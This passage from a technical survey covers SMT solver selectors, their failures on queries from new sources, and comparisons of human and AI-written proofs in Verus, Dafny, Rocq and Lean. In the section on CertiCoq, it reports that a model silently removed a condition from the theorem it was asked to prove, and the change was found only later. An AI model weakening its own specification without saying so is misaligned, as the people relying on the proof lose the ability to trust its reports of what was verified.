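### How the best solver changes with the source

Shah and colleagues gave each solver 60 seconds per query and counted only "unsatisfiable" as a success. Sundance always outputs a proof that another program can check, so they turned on proof output in Z3 and cvc5 too, and ran Z3 a second time without it. Alt-Ergo, a solver built for program verification, does not produce proofs. The table gives the percentage of queries solved.

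| Solver | Verus, held-out | Dafny | F*, all | DICE* only | vWasm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, no proof output | 99.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| Z3, proof output | 97.7 | 66.5 | 97.7 | – | – |
| cvc5, proof output | 95.3 | 69.8 | 54.9 | 9.0 | 96.4 |
| Sundance, proof output | 90.2 | 73.7 | 56.7 | 25.6 | 84.8 |
| Alt-Ergo | 82.8 | 70.4 | 59.3 | 22.7 | 92.5 |

The first row is not a fair measure of cvc5, because cvc5 was run with proof output on, which verifiers don't normally use. Proof output lowers Z3's result on the Dafny queries by more than 31 percentage points and may slow cvc5 too, so cvc5's 69.8% on Dafny could understate what a Dafny user would get from it. The paper gives no figures for cvc5 without proofs.

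Leaving the first row aside, the order of the other four nearly reverses between Verus and Dafny. Z3 with proofs goes from first to last, while Sundance and Alt-Ergo go from third and fourth to first and second. Differences between the verifiers' translations could explain this, but they can't explain the reversal in the last two columns, because DICE* and vWasm both use F*. The order is cvc5, Alt-Ergo, Sundance on vWasm and the opposite on DICE*. cvc5 is at 96.4% on vWasm and 9.0% on DICE*.

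DICE* queries have a median size of 14 megabytes and take several seconds just to read and preprocess. Shah and colleagues believe Z3 can handle them because it efficiently matches triggers against very large numbers of terms. A predictor that uses file size as a feature might well detect that DICE* is different, but if it had been trained only on vWasm, it would have no data on how cvc5 performs on a 14-megabyte query.

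These figures also give a real counterpart to the tipping point in the two-solver example. The overall F* percentages imply that DICE* supplies about 47% of the F* queries. If its share is s, the percentages solved are

```
cvc5:       96.4 − 87.4·s
Alt-Ergo:   92.5 − 69.8·s
```

The two are equal at s ≈ 22%. With fewer DICE* queries than that, cvc5 is the better fixed choice of the two, and with more, Alt-Ergo is. So the "single best" of these two solvers on F* depends on how many queries the collectors happened to take from each project. (This counts solved queries only. PAR-2 would put the threshold somewhere else.)

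The ranking of solvers also depends on the time limit. With one second per query on the held-out Verus set, Z3 without proofs still leads, followed by Sundance at 75.4%, Z3 with proofs at 62.1% and cvc5 at 60.7%. By 60 seconds, Z3 with proofs and cvc5 have overtaken Sundance. A team that sets short limits for interactive work would therefore want a different solver from a team that verifies everything overnight, even on identical queries.

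### What is missing, and for whom

The verification sets contain finished proofs. They leave out drafts with missing hints, obligations that are false because the code or the invariant is wrong, and lemmas that someone gave up on. Verifiers also tend to switch off model-based instantiation, the technique Z3 would need to confirm that a formula with "for all" statements can be satisfied. Z3 therefore seldom clearly refutes a false obligation, and a predictor trained only on successes has no examples from which to learn to recognize a hopeless run.

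SMT-LIB as a whole does include satisfiable formulas. According to SMT-COMP's *ABV (Single Query Track)* (2025), cvc5 solved 1,315 of 2,487 ABV formulas, and 812 of those were satisfiable. These satisfiable formulas are a poor substitute for failed drafts, because a four-kilobyte formula from an automatic tool has little in common with a Verus query that contains thousands of lines of standard axioms and one wrong invariant. The competition also removes formulas that are easy for every solver, while developers remove those that are too hard for Z3, so the two collections together do not represent daily use.

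Most of these gaps would also affect a person starting a new verification project today. People send failing drafts to the solver too, and the training data contains none of those. A new project can differ from old ones as much as DICE* differs from vWasm, and the papers on those two systems date from 2021 and 2022, before language models could plausibly have written proofs on that scale. Solvers also change from year to year. On ABV, cvc5 solved 837 formulas in the 2024 competition and 1,315 in 2025, out of 2,487 each time, so a predictor using 2024 timings would have been badly out of date in 2025, whoever wrote the programs.

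The two Verus sets also differ from each other. Every solver in the table except Z3 without proofs did better on the newer projects. For example, cvc5 went from 88.4% to 95.3%, and Alt-Ergo from 79.8% to 82.8%. The paper does not report whether any of the newer code was written with help from a language model. By 2025 some of it could have been, so the difference may not be just normal variation between human projects.

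Z3 also filters finished AI-written code. If Verus accepts a proof that a model wrote, Z3 has solved every query in it, just as with a human proof, so finished proofs by models and humans should be alike in this respect. They are more likely to differ in the failed drafts, whose number and kind may change when an agent can retry for hours, and in the annotations that remain in the final version. A test for these differences would have to compare AI-written code with new human projects that use the same verifier and the same version of Z3. A comparison with the old collections could not separate the author's effect from everything else that has changed since.

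## Tests of trained predictors and selectors on new formulas

Most published tests of SMT selectors use test formulas that are new but come from the same collection and sources as the training formulas. Testing on formulas from a different source is harder, and closer to what happens when a language model starts writing the code. Few such tests exist, and selectors do much worse in them.

### How the main systems choose a solver

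*MachSMT* (Scott, Niemetz and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that later papers use as a baseline. MachSMT computes 162 numbers, called features, from the text of a query. Most are counts, such as how many "for all" statements or bit-vector operations the file contains, and one is the file's size. If a feature takes too long to compute (ten seconds by default), MachSMT records it as −1. It then rescales the features and multiplies them in pairs, so that the model can use combinations such as many "for all" statements together with many multiplications. This produces more than 13,000 features, which MachSMT reduces to 35 with principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated features with a few combinations of them.

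A separate model for each solver predicts its runtime from those 35 numbers, and MachSMT chooses the solver with the shortest predicted runtime. Each model is an ensemble of 200 decision trees. A second version of MachSMT instead predicts which solver in each pair will be faster. On data from the 2019 and 2020 competitions, MachSMT beat the competition winner in 54 divisions. Scott and colleagues also mention users whose solver configuration worked very well until their application changed, which is an example of distribution shift.

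*Sibyl* (Leeson, Dwyer and Filieri, 2023) selects a solver for each query using a graph neural network instead of hand-designed features. Sibyl turns the query into a graph in which each expression is a node linked to its parts. The network repeatedly updates the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours, with learned weights for how much each neighbour counts. It then scores every solver, and Sibyl picks the one with the highest score. During training, a faster solver's score has to exceed a slower one's by a margin that depends on how many ranks apart they are.

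*SMTgazer* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) learns a schedule, an ordered list of solvers with a time slot for each, rather than choosing a single solver. If a solver hasn't finished by the end of its slot, the next one starts. SMTgazer uses the 189 features of a later version of MachSMT to cluster similar training queries, then searches for the schedule with the lowest total PAR-2 for each cluster. After trying a schedule, it fits a model of how total PAR-2 depends on the solvers and their slots, and uses that model to pick the next schedule to try. A new query gets the schedule of the nearest cluster.

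Two bit-vector formulas from the same family illustrate the trade-off. Yices, which is strong on such formulas, solves one in 2.4 seconds and the other in 304. Bitwuzla takes 3.8 and 175 seconds, while Z3 and cvc5 time out on both. A schedule that runs Yices for 220 seconds and then Bitwuzla would solve the easier formula in 2.4 seconds and the harder one in 395, including the 220 seconds spent on Yices. A selector that chose only Bitwuzla would solve the harder formula in 175 seconds, and one that chose only Z3 would fail. A schedule is less likely to miss a proof because of a bad first choice, but the time spent on that choice still counts towards the runtime.

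SMT-Select, by Lu and colleagues, also chooses a single solver, using pairwise predictions. The full version combines a graph neural network with a small language model that converts the benchmark's text description into numbers. A "Lite" version replaces the graph with 215 simple features, and a text-only version uses only the description.

SMT-Select and Sibyl also weight mistakes differently in training. In the three-query table from the first section, solver A beats solver B by 27 seconds on Query 1 and by 111 seconds on Query 2, where B times out. SMT-Select's training weights the mistake of choosing B over A about four times as heavily on Query 2 as on Query 1. Sibyl's training uses the same margin for both queries because A is one rank ahead of B each time.

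### The 2026 experiment on competition formulas

Lu and colleagues tested MachSMT, Sibyl and several versions of SMT-Select on solver times from the 2024 competition, which had a 20-minute limit per query. For each logic, they trained on a random 75% of the formulas and tested on the rest. They did this five times and averaged the results. A selector's own computing time counted towards its PAR-2 score.

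The tests used nine logics in which the virtual best solver solved at least 50 more formulas than the competition winner, which served as the single best solver. A selector therefore had room to improve on that solver in all nine logics, unlike on finished Verus projects.

The table gives the percentage of the gap closed. "Graph + family" adds only the name of the benchmark family to the graph version, and "Graph + text" adds the full description.

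| Logic | MachSMT | Sibyl | Lite | Graph | Graph + family | Graph + text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABV (arrays, bit-vectors) | 8 | 18 | 71 | 77 | 78 | 79 |
| ALIA (arrays, linear integers) | 28 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 62 | 68 |
| BV (bit-vectors with "for all") | 17 | 12 | 38 | 42 | 50 | 54 |
| QF_BV (bit-vectors) | 7 | −29 | 35 | 48 | 50 | 58 |
| QF_IDL (integer differences) | 6 | −30 | 65 | 70 | 80 | 82 |
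| QF_LIA (linear integers) | 85 | 77 | 89 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| QF_NRA (non-linear reals) | 17 | −4 | 45 | 51 | 53 | 55 |
| QF_SLIA (strings) | 77 | – | 91 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| UFNIA ("for all", non-linear integers) | −129 | – | 15 | 24 | 27 | 32 |

The older selectors often did poorly even on formulas from familiar sources. Lu and colleagues tested Sibyl on seven logics, and it did worse than the competition winner on three of them. They tested MachSMT on nine, and it closed less than 30% of the gap on six and did much worse than the winner on UFNIA.

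The features explain only part of this. SMT-Select Lite uses features much like MachSMT's and a simpler learning method, yet it closes 71% of the gap in ABV, while MachSMT closes 8%. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to weighting each training query by how much solving time depends on the choice of solver. MachSMT's pairwise version, which lacks those weights, scored 31% in ABV but −62% in QF_BV and −306% in UFNIA. Bad choices by MachSMT on AI-written code would therefore be weak evidence about the code itself, since the training method could also cause them.

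UFNIA is probably the closest of the nine logics to what Verus and Dafny produce. It is the only one that combines "for all" statements with uninterpreted functions, about which the solver may assume only what the query states. Verifiers rely heavily on both. It is also where every selector in the table scored lowest except Sibyl, which Lu and colleagues did not evaluate there because its parser cannot read 83.8% of the formulas. (The parser doesn't support integer division, among other operations.)

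MachSMT's −129% corresponds to fairly few formulas. The competition winner, cvc5, solved 3,688 of the 6,279 UFNIA formulas, and the virtual best solver solved 3,759. In a test set of about 1,570 formulas, a perfect selector would on average solve 16.4 more than cvc5. MachSMT solved 22.8 fewer than cvc5, about 1.5% of the test set, and the full version of SMT-Select solved 5.8 more. MachSMT's percentage is so extreme only because the gap between cvc5 and a perfect selector is small, but a user would still have done better by always running cvc5 than by using MachSMT.

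Scores also varied between the five splits. In BV, the graph version averaged 189 seconds with a standard deviation of 62. The BV test set has only 260 formulas, so one additional unsolved formula raises the average by as much as nine seconds. Lu and colleagues think the variation comes mostly from some test sets being harder than others, and that the order of the selectors stays much the same. A difference of one or two points in the table is still weak evidence that one selector is better than another.

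The competition's 20-minute limit also differs from everyday verification. Why3's default limit was five seconds when Healy and colleagues studied it. A solver that takes five minutes on a formula gets full credit in the competition but would time out under Why3's default.

### How much comes from recognising the source

A random split treats formulas as independent draws from D, although many come from the same tool or application. Under a 75/25 split, a test formula from a family of five has at least one other member of its family in the training set about 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.25⁴). For a family of hundreds, this is practically certain.

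A selector that uses only the family's name, picking the solver that did best on that family's training formulas, could score well on a random split without any information about a formula's structure. On a family missing from the training set, it would need a default solver. Putting each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set would expose this weakness, but Lu and colleagues used only random splits.

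Their family-name experiment is a partial substitute. They reduced each description to a sentence that names only the logic and the family. In QF_IDL, adding this sentence to the graph version raised the gap closed from 70% to 80%, and the rest of the description added less than two points. The family name accounted for 7 of the 11 points that the full description added in BV, but only 2 of 10 in QF_BV and 2 of 7 in UFNIA. In QF_LIA, it slightly lowered the score.

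Like the text descriptions discussed earlier, the name can help only by identifying a formula's source, so some of the gain would probably vanish on formulas from a new source. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, and the table doesn't show how large the loss would be. The graph network can probably already recognise many families from their structure. If so, the selector depends on the source more than the extra points from the name suggest. In QF_LIA, for instance, the text-only version closed 92% of the gap without using the formula, almost the same as the graph version's 93%.

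The ABV results suggest the opposite. All ABV formulas come from one tool, Ultimate Automizer, and the family name adds only one point. But the graph version closes 77% of the gap, so it must be detecting differences among formulas from the same tool. Even in ABV, formulas from closely related C programs may be in both the training and test sets.

For a verifier, a text description would probably do little to distinguish human work from a model's, because two Dafny projects could have nearly identical descriptions whoever wrote them. Many UFNIA descriptions are also almost the same, and the text-only version scored −4% there.

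### From competition formulas to queries from software tools

Luo and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to a change of author. They trained SMTgazer on queries from one source and tested it on another, using three sources with the same set of solvers:

- 8,748 bit-vector formulas from the 2021 solver competition.
- 100,000 queries from ESBMC, a model checker for C programs, which had produced nearly 700,000 from 11,369 C files.
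- 93,996 queries from KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, run on 25 programs.

The ESBMC and KLEE queries came from the earlier work on Sibyl. Luo and colleagues removed queries that no solver could solve and set a 20-minute limit. The table gives average PAR-2 in seconds, with the number of unsolved test queries in brackets. "Same source" means SMTgazer was trained on other queries from the source in the second column.

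| Trained on | Tested on | SMTgazer, transferred | SMTgazer, same source | Yices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | ESBMC | 2.88 (13.7) | 1.67 (9.4) | 2.18 (18) |
| KLEE | ESBMC | 8.03 (5.0) | 1.67 (9.4) | 2.18 (18) |
| Competition | KLEE | 3.92 (0.0) | 0.32 (0.1) | 0.40 (0) |
| ESBMC | KLEE | 4.06 (0.4) | 0.32 (0.1) | 0.40 (0) |
| ESBMC | Competition | 43.27 (17.8) | 33.12 (12.8) | 41.16 (18) |
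| KLEE | Competition | 73.12 (16.4) | 33.12 (12.8) | 41.16 (18) |

SMTgazer beat Yices in all three tests where the training and test formulas came from the same source, but lost to Yices in all six tests where the source changed. Yices also had the lowest total time of any single solver on each of the three training sets, so in those six tests a user would have done better by always running the solver that was fastest on the training set.

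The transferred schedules had gap-closed scores between −7% and −366% on the ESBMC and competition queries, and about −2,100% on KLEE. Yices was already within 0.17 seconds of the virtual best solver on KLEE, so the raw times, which rose from 0.32 to about 4 seconds, are more informative there.

Luo and colleagues conclude from the unsolved counts that SMTgazer generalises well. Those counts did change little, and on the ESBMC queries the transferred schedules even left fewer unsolved than Yices did, but the transferred schedules took longer. The first solver in the schedule was probably more often the wrong choice and used up its slot before a better one could start. The first slot averaged 220 seconds across SMTgazer's schedules, so if one KLEE query in sixty wasted such a slot, the average time would rise by 3.7 seconds, roughly the increase in the table. The paper doesn't break the times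 down this way, so the first solver could instead have been slightly slower on most queries.

A selector that commits to one solver has no second slot, so the same wrong choices would become timeouts, each counted as 2,400 seconds. Luo and colleagues did not run the transfer test on MachSMT or Sibyl. Leeson and colleagues report evidence that Sibyl generalises better than earlier techniques.

Sibyl's results varied widely in Luo and colleagues' same-source tests. It was the best system on KLEE queries, averaging 0.27 seconds, but it failed to solve 1,598 of 2,495 competition formulas that combine uninterpreted functions with linear arithmetic, compared with 26 for cvc5 alone. Unsupported operations may be part of the reason, given the parser's trouble with UFNIA, and they can make a selector fail on a new kind of query before it makes any prediction.

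SMTgazer transferred worst to other sources when trained on KLEE, even though it had more than twice as many training queries from KLEE as from the competition. This held for transfer to ESBMC and to the competition. The KLEE queries came from just 25 programs. The evidence is weak because there are only three sources, but it suggests that training on many queries from a few programs transfers poorly to other programs. The verification sets described in the previous section have the same weakness.

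### Whole programs held out in Why3

Healy, Monahan and Power (2016), in *Evaluating the use of a general-purpose benchmark suite for domain-specific SMT-solving*, warned that general-purpose formula collections may misrepresent how solvers perform in software verification. The following year, they trained their solver selector, Where4, on verification obligations instead. They split the 128 Why3 example programs by file, 96 for training and 32 for testing, so no test obligation came from the same file as a training obligation.

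Where4 first runs the solver Alt-Ergo for one second to settle easy obligations. For the rest, it predicts how well each of eight solvers will perform and calls them from best to worst until one gives a conclusive answer. It proved 203 of the 263 test obligations, compared with 177 for Alt-Ergo, the best single solver.

Calling all eight solvers in any order would also have proved 203 obligations, so the count reflects the portfolio more than the predictions. Time is a better test of the predictions. Where4 averaged 1.98 seconds per proved obligation, against 5.70 for a random order and 0.37 for a perfect one. With a cut-off that skipped solvers whose predicted cost was too high, it proved 192 obligations, still 15 more than Alt-Ergo. The predictions therefore remained useful on programs absent from the training set.

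The benefit was smaller for whole programs. A program counts as verified only when all its obligations are proved. Where4 verified 11 of the 32 files, one more than Alt-Ergo.

This split is stricter than Lu and colleagues' but much less strict than testing on programs from a different source, because all 128 programs ship with Why3. Healy and colleagues point out that the programs' developers would naturally have written ones that Alt-Ergo could prove, because Alt-Ergo was designed for use with Why3. Why3 programs written by a language model might lack that bias, or might reproduce it if the model learned from the same examples.

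### Out-of-distribution tests in optimisation

Researchers in numerical optimisation have tested more systematically how trained models perform on problems from a new source. The design of their experiments carries over to SMT solvers, but the numerical results don't, because their algorithms search for the lowest value of a function and are scored on the quality of the best solution found within a fixed budget.

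Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues (2025) compared selectors built on several kinds of features, including hand-designed statistics and representations from neural networks. On problems outside the training distribution, none of the selectors beat the single best solver.

*Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* adds practical problems to academic ones. Its four problem sets are two academic benchmarks, 400 robot-movement tasks and 400 drone path-planning tasks, with eight algorithms to choose from. The study trained a selector on one set and tested it on all four, and repeated this for problems with between 6 and 30 variables. The baseline ignored the features and always picked the algorithm with the best average on the training set.

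Most transfers failed, with some exceptions. With six variables, a selector trained on one academic benchmark beat the baseline on drone problems by as much as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 when the researchers rescaled the problems to a common range. With 24 or 30 variables, selectors trained on the robot tasks beat the baseline by 0.1 to 0.2. When the training data included problems from all four sets, every selector beat the baseline.

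The paper also measured overlap between the sets by pairing problems with similar features and counting the pairs that spanned two sets. For most pairs of sets with six variables, the count was below 6% of its maximum. Rescaling increased the overlap but did not consistently improve the choices, which fits the earlier point that similar features don't guarantee good selection.

An earlier experiment that the paper summarises suggests that the decline can be gradual. A model trained on standard test problems made good predictions for blends of those problems that were close to the originals. Its predictions got worse with distance, until they were about as accurate as assuming each algorithm's average rank.

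### Obligations from AI-written code

No published test of these four systems, or of any other trained SMT predictor, appears to use obligations from AI-written code, so the results above support only inferences about performance on such obligations.

Switching from human to AI authors under the same verifier is probably a smaller change than switching from a C model checker to a symbolic execution engine, where a different tool generates the whole query. Random splits are likely to give too optimistic an estimate of performance on AI-written code, and Luo and colleagues' transfers may give too pessimistic an estimate. The Why3 experiment is between them in difficulty, but the same community of people wrote its training and test programs. It gives some reason to expect useful predictions on new programs for the same verifier, if the author's habits don't matter too much.

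After a bad prediction, a solver schedule would probably take longer but still complete most of its proofs, as SMTgazer's did. A selector that commits to one solver could lose proofs as well as time.

These experiments leave a larger gap in the evidence on runtime prediction itself. None of them measured how the error in predicted runtime changes with the source of the queries, even for human-written code. The SMT transfer test measured the performance of the schedules but did not report errors in predicted seconds. Dafny and Verus users normally run Z3 alone, so they have more use for a forecast of how long Z3 will take than for a choice among solvers.

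## Comparisons of human and machine proofs of the same code

The effect of AI-written code on the distribution of queries depends on how differently people and language models write. The most direct evidence comes from studies in which a model proves a function that a person has already proved. The verifier, program and specification are the same in both proofs, so any difference in the queries must come from the annotations. However, most of these studies count lines of proof, which doesn't show how long the solver takes, because an extra line can make it slower or faster.

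### The matched comparison in VeruSAGE-Bench

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) extracted the 849 proof tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench* from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a key-value store. Each task is a single function in a file with all the code it depends on. They deleted the human proof and had a model write a new one for Verus to check. A separate tool caught forbidden changes, such as edits to the code or the specification. In 460 tasks the human proof had used helper lemmas, and the file kept their statements so that the model could call them too.

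Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, proved 688 of the tasks. For these tasks, people had added a median of 9 lines of proof and a mean of 17.3, while the model added a median of 24 and a mean of 44.2. The human proof was very rarely longer than the model's.

These 688 tasks are probably the easier ones. Over all 849 tasks, the human proof of the target function averaged 43 lines. If Yang and colleagues counted lines the same way for both figures, the human proofs of the 161 failed tasks averaged about 150 lines. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about long proofs, where solver time is likely to matter most.

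The study also measured overlap, the number of lines two proofs share divided by the number of distinct lines across both. The median was 6.5% over 830 tasks, some of which the model had failed. For example, a 9-line proof and a 24-line proof with two lines in common overlap by 2/31, or 6.5%. Even if the longer proof contained every line of the shorter one, the overlap would be 9/24, or 37.5%, so the difference in length accounts for part of the low figure. Lines that differ only in variable names also count as different, although the formulas mean the same thing.

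The 6.5% doesn't show that models are unusual, because there was no second set of human proofs to compare with, and two experts working separately might also share few lines. The setting may also exaggerate the difference, because the model could not see the project's other proofs, which it could imitate in a real repository. When Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished human proofs of 17 functions from Atmosphere, the operating system in the benchmark, it completed 16 of them, compared with 6 when it started from scratch. Queries from proofs written partly by a human and partly by a model may look more like the project's older ones.

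Sonnet 4.5 also used proof by contradiction more than people did, which produces a different kind of query. Normally the negated goal supplies terms for triggers to match, such as a[j₀] in the upper-bound example. A proof by contradiction ends with `assert(false)`, and the negation of "false" is "true", which supplies no terms. The triggers can then match only terms already in the assumptions.

The model also used Verus' non-linear prover less and its library of arithmetic lemmas more. In 11 of the memory allocator tasks, the developers had used the non-linear prover and the model didn't. The model proved seven of these with library lemmas and failed the other four. The non-linear prover reasons directly about products of variables, while a library lemma supplies a fact about them, so the same arithmetic can reach the solver as a different kind of query. This shift would not appear in Shah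 and colleagues' query sets, which exclude non-linear arithmetic.

### Lines that the solver did not need

One of Sonnet 4.5's proofs in Atmosphere shows where some of the extra length comes from. The lemma is about removing the first element of a sequence:

```
for all s, v:   len(s) > 0  and  s[0] ≠ v
                →  ( skip(s, 1) contains v  ↔  s contains v )
```

Here `skip(s, 1)` is `s` without its first element. Lines 1 to 3 of the proof state the goal, and line 4 brings in a library lemma about `skip` and `contains`. Verus can derive the goal from that lemma alone, so lines 5 to 20 are unnecessary.

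In those 16 lines the model wrote out the argument in both directions. If the shortened sequence contains v, then the full sequence holds v at some position from 1 onwards, and so contains it. For the converse, the model picked a position i where the full sequence holds v, derived a contradiction for i = 0, and concluded that v remains after the first element is removed. The argument is correct, but it adds six assertions, three of which follow immediately from the lines before them.

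Yang and colleagues attribute such proofs to the model's poor ability to predict what Verus and its solver can prove without hints. The model often guesses which facts might complete the argument and relies on Verus to check them. They found the same weakness in the newer Claude Opus 4.5. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limitation in models used to prove competition mathematics problems in Dafny. Dafny solved 95 of the 244 test problems with an empty proof, but the models could not predict which steps Z3 would prove without help.

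People leave unnecessary lines in their proofs as well. Bai and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes each assertion in a Verus project in turn and restores it only if verification fails without it. The tool kept 2,218 of the 4,966 assertions in the four projects they tested. In IronKV, a key-value store, the number fell from 646 to 268. Developers add assertions to find out why a proof fails, and may then keep them as documentation or forget to remove them.

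Unnecessary assertions therefore don't show that a machine wrote a proof, since the query sets from human projects contain thousands of them. IronKV is also one of the systems in VeruSAGE-Bench, so the human line counts there probably include unnecessary assertions. Yang and colleagues don't report how many assertions in the model's proofs are unnecessary, so it is unclear whether a larger share of its lines is unnecessary or it writes more lines of every kind.

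The difference in length was much smaller in a study of Dafny programs. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, removed the annotations from 110 small programs and had models write new ones. When the models succeeded without repair rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's programs were about 9% longer than the manual versions, and GPT-5.2's were 5% or 14% longer, depending on its reasoning setting. These percentages are for the whole program, and annotations make up only about a third of the lines in this collection, so a program that is 9% longer has roughly a quarter more annotation.

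Faria and colleagues found that programs became significantly longer when a model kept revising them in response to verifier errors. Each round tends to add helper assertions without removing the earlier ones. They wrote a tool that removes annotations from the finished program only if it still verifies without them and takes no longer to verify. Some annotations that a proof doesn't need may still reduce the solver's running time.

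Current models may also write differently from those in these studies, so the median of 24 lines and the 9% are not fixed properties of AI-written proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a workflow that uses Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Before the proof begins, the workflow tests whether each part of an invariant is needed. Once every obligation verifies on its own, a later stage restructures the proof until the whole file verifies within its resource limits. Such proofs could have fewer unnecessary lines than Sonnet 4.5's, or at least fewer that slow the solver, but the study has no human proofs of the same programs for comparison.

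### Loop invariants in small programs and in real systems

Many studies of AI-written proofs use small programs, whose proofs look quite different from those of larger systems. Yang and colleagues compared their benchmark with three earlier ones for Verus. The table gives averages per task.

| Benchmark | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Of which loop invariants | Loops | Helper lemmas |
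|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 8 | 11 | 7 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval-Verus | 25 | 29 | 7 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| AlphaVerus | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 498 | 54 | 1 | 0.08 | 2.6 |

Loop invariants account for 64% of the proof lines in VerusBench but less than 2% in VeruSAGE-Bench, where most functions contain no loops. Developers of large systems instead break long proofs into helper lemmas. They also use features that rarely appear in the small programs. For example, 17% of the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench use Verus' bit-vector solver, but none of the tasks in the other three benchmarks do.

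AI-written solutions to small problems mostly produce queries about entering, repeating and leaving loops. A predictor retrained on these queries would learn little about those from a real system, where the solver has to combine lemmas under a long specification. Comparisons of human and machine queries also have to use the same kind of program, because otherwise the difference between a textbook exercise and an operating system could easily be mistaken for a difference between authors.

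*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), an example of work on small programs, describes a tool that removes invariants a model should not have written. In one example, a method searches an array for the first element larger than everything in an initial stretch, and returns the last index if there is none. The model added the invariant that the result is already the last index once the loop counter reaches the end of the array. The proof doesn't need this invariant, which fails on the final pass because the code sets the result to the last index only after the loop.

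When Dafny reports that an invariant does not hold from one loop pass to the next, the tool prunes it and retries the proof with the rest. If the proof still fails, the tool restores the original version and the model tries again. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pruning raised the share of verified programs by about 12 percentage points on the HumanEval problems and 3 points on DafnyBench, a larger collection. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gains were about 6 and 3 points.

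DafnyPro prunes invariants that fail on the final pass, which create false obligations, whereas Sonnet 4.5's extra lines in Atmosphere were true and easy to prove. True but unnecessary invariants stay, because Dafny reports no error for them. Pruning therefore reduces the number of queries that cannot succeed but may leave many redundant facts in finished proofs. Banerjee and colleagues did not compare the models' invariants with human ones, and both models are now old.

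### Related proofs in Rocq and shortened proofs in Lean

Users of the proof assistants Rocq and Lean normally write a proof as a script of commands called tactics. The system runs the script and checks the result, usually without an SMT solver. Evidence from these systems is therefore relevant to how models write proofs and how proof length relates to checking time, but it is not direct evidence about Z3.

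*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a proof for CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq programs. CertiCoq can translate a program into continuation-passing style (CPS), which passes each result to a function representing the rest of the computation, or into administrative normal form (ANF), which names every intermediate result. Human experts had proved the CPS translation correct in 5,294 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote almost all of the ANF proof, which has 7,783 lines.

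This comparison is less closely matched than the one in VeruSAGE-Bench because the two proofs concern different translations. The model used the human proof as a template, which probably made the two more alike than independent proofs would be. The ANF proof is harder in some respects because it has to keep track of how program fragments nest, but it avoids some intermediate steps that complicate the CPS proof. It also proves less, since it doesn't cover programs that never terminate, as the CPS proof does. Paraskevopoulou takes the extra 47% in length as a sign that the model is wordier, but some of it must come from differences in the mathematics. Nearly all of the increase is in the proof of the main theorem, which takes 4,755 lines for ANF and 2,243 for CPS.

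The model also changed the theorem it was supposed to prove. When it could not handle non-terminating programs, it removed a condition without reporting this, and the change was discovered only later, during work on the top-level theorem. If a model did this in Dafny or Verus, the solver would receive an easier obligation than the user intended. Solver times for human and AI-written proofs are therefore comparable only if someone has checked that the specifications match.

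Machine proofs can also be much shorter than human ones. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, gave models a single attempt at each theorem in two Rocq projects. OpenAI's o4-mini proved one theorem about distributed systems in four tactics, while the human proof used 29. The shorter proof relied on the fact that the theorem was the contrapositive of the one just before it. Bayazıt and colleagues picked such cases because they were interesting, so they are not evidence of typical proof length. The models also received no error messages, so their proofs could not accumulate patches as in Faria and colleagues' repair rounds.

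In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) measured checking time. They trained a model to shorten Lean proofs and applied it to proofs that another model, Goedel-Prover-V2, had written for two sets of mathematics problems. In each round their model generated many shorter versions, and the shortest that Lean accepted became the starting point for the next round. In a second experiment they minimised Lean's "heartbeats" instead of length. Heartbeats count the work Lean does and are similar in purpose to Z3's resource units.

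| Proofs | Minimised | Average length in tokens | More than 10% faster | More than 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (75) | Length | 1,468 → 811 | 50 | 22 |
| miniF2F (194) | Length | 334 → 75 | 114 | 56 |
| miniF2F (194) | Heartbeats | slightly longer than above | 138 | 81 |

Shorter proofs usually took less time to check, but many were hardly faster and some were much slower. The slow ones typically replaced a longer, efficient argument with a short command that tries every case. Minimising heartbeats instead of length eliminated these slow proofs but made the proofs slightly longer. Length is therefore an imperfect guide to checking time even in Lean, which executes the script more or less as written. It is probably a worse guide for an SMT solver, which may use a fact many times or never.

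### What an added line does to the query

An assertion adds a goal and, once proved, an assumption for later goals. It may also contain new terms that triggers can match. A lemma call adds the lemma's precondition as a goal and its conclusion, for the values in the call, as an assumption. The solver proves the lemma itself separately, usually from a smaller set of facts.

These effects are easy to follow in the upper-bound loop. The query that checks whether a pass preserves the invariant contains two terms of the form a[…]: a[i], and a[j₀] from the negated goal. As before, ub' is the bound after the pass. The table shows three true but unnecessary additions that an author might make.

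| Addition to the loop body | New goals | Change to the original query |
|---|---|---|
| Assert ub ≤ ub' | 1 | One simple fact, no new a[…] terms |
| Assert that a[j] ≤ ub' for all j < i | 1 | A second "for all" fact that matches every a[…] term |
| For each k from 0 to 14, assert that if k < i then a[k] ≤ ub | 15 | Fifteen new a[…] terms and no new information |

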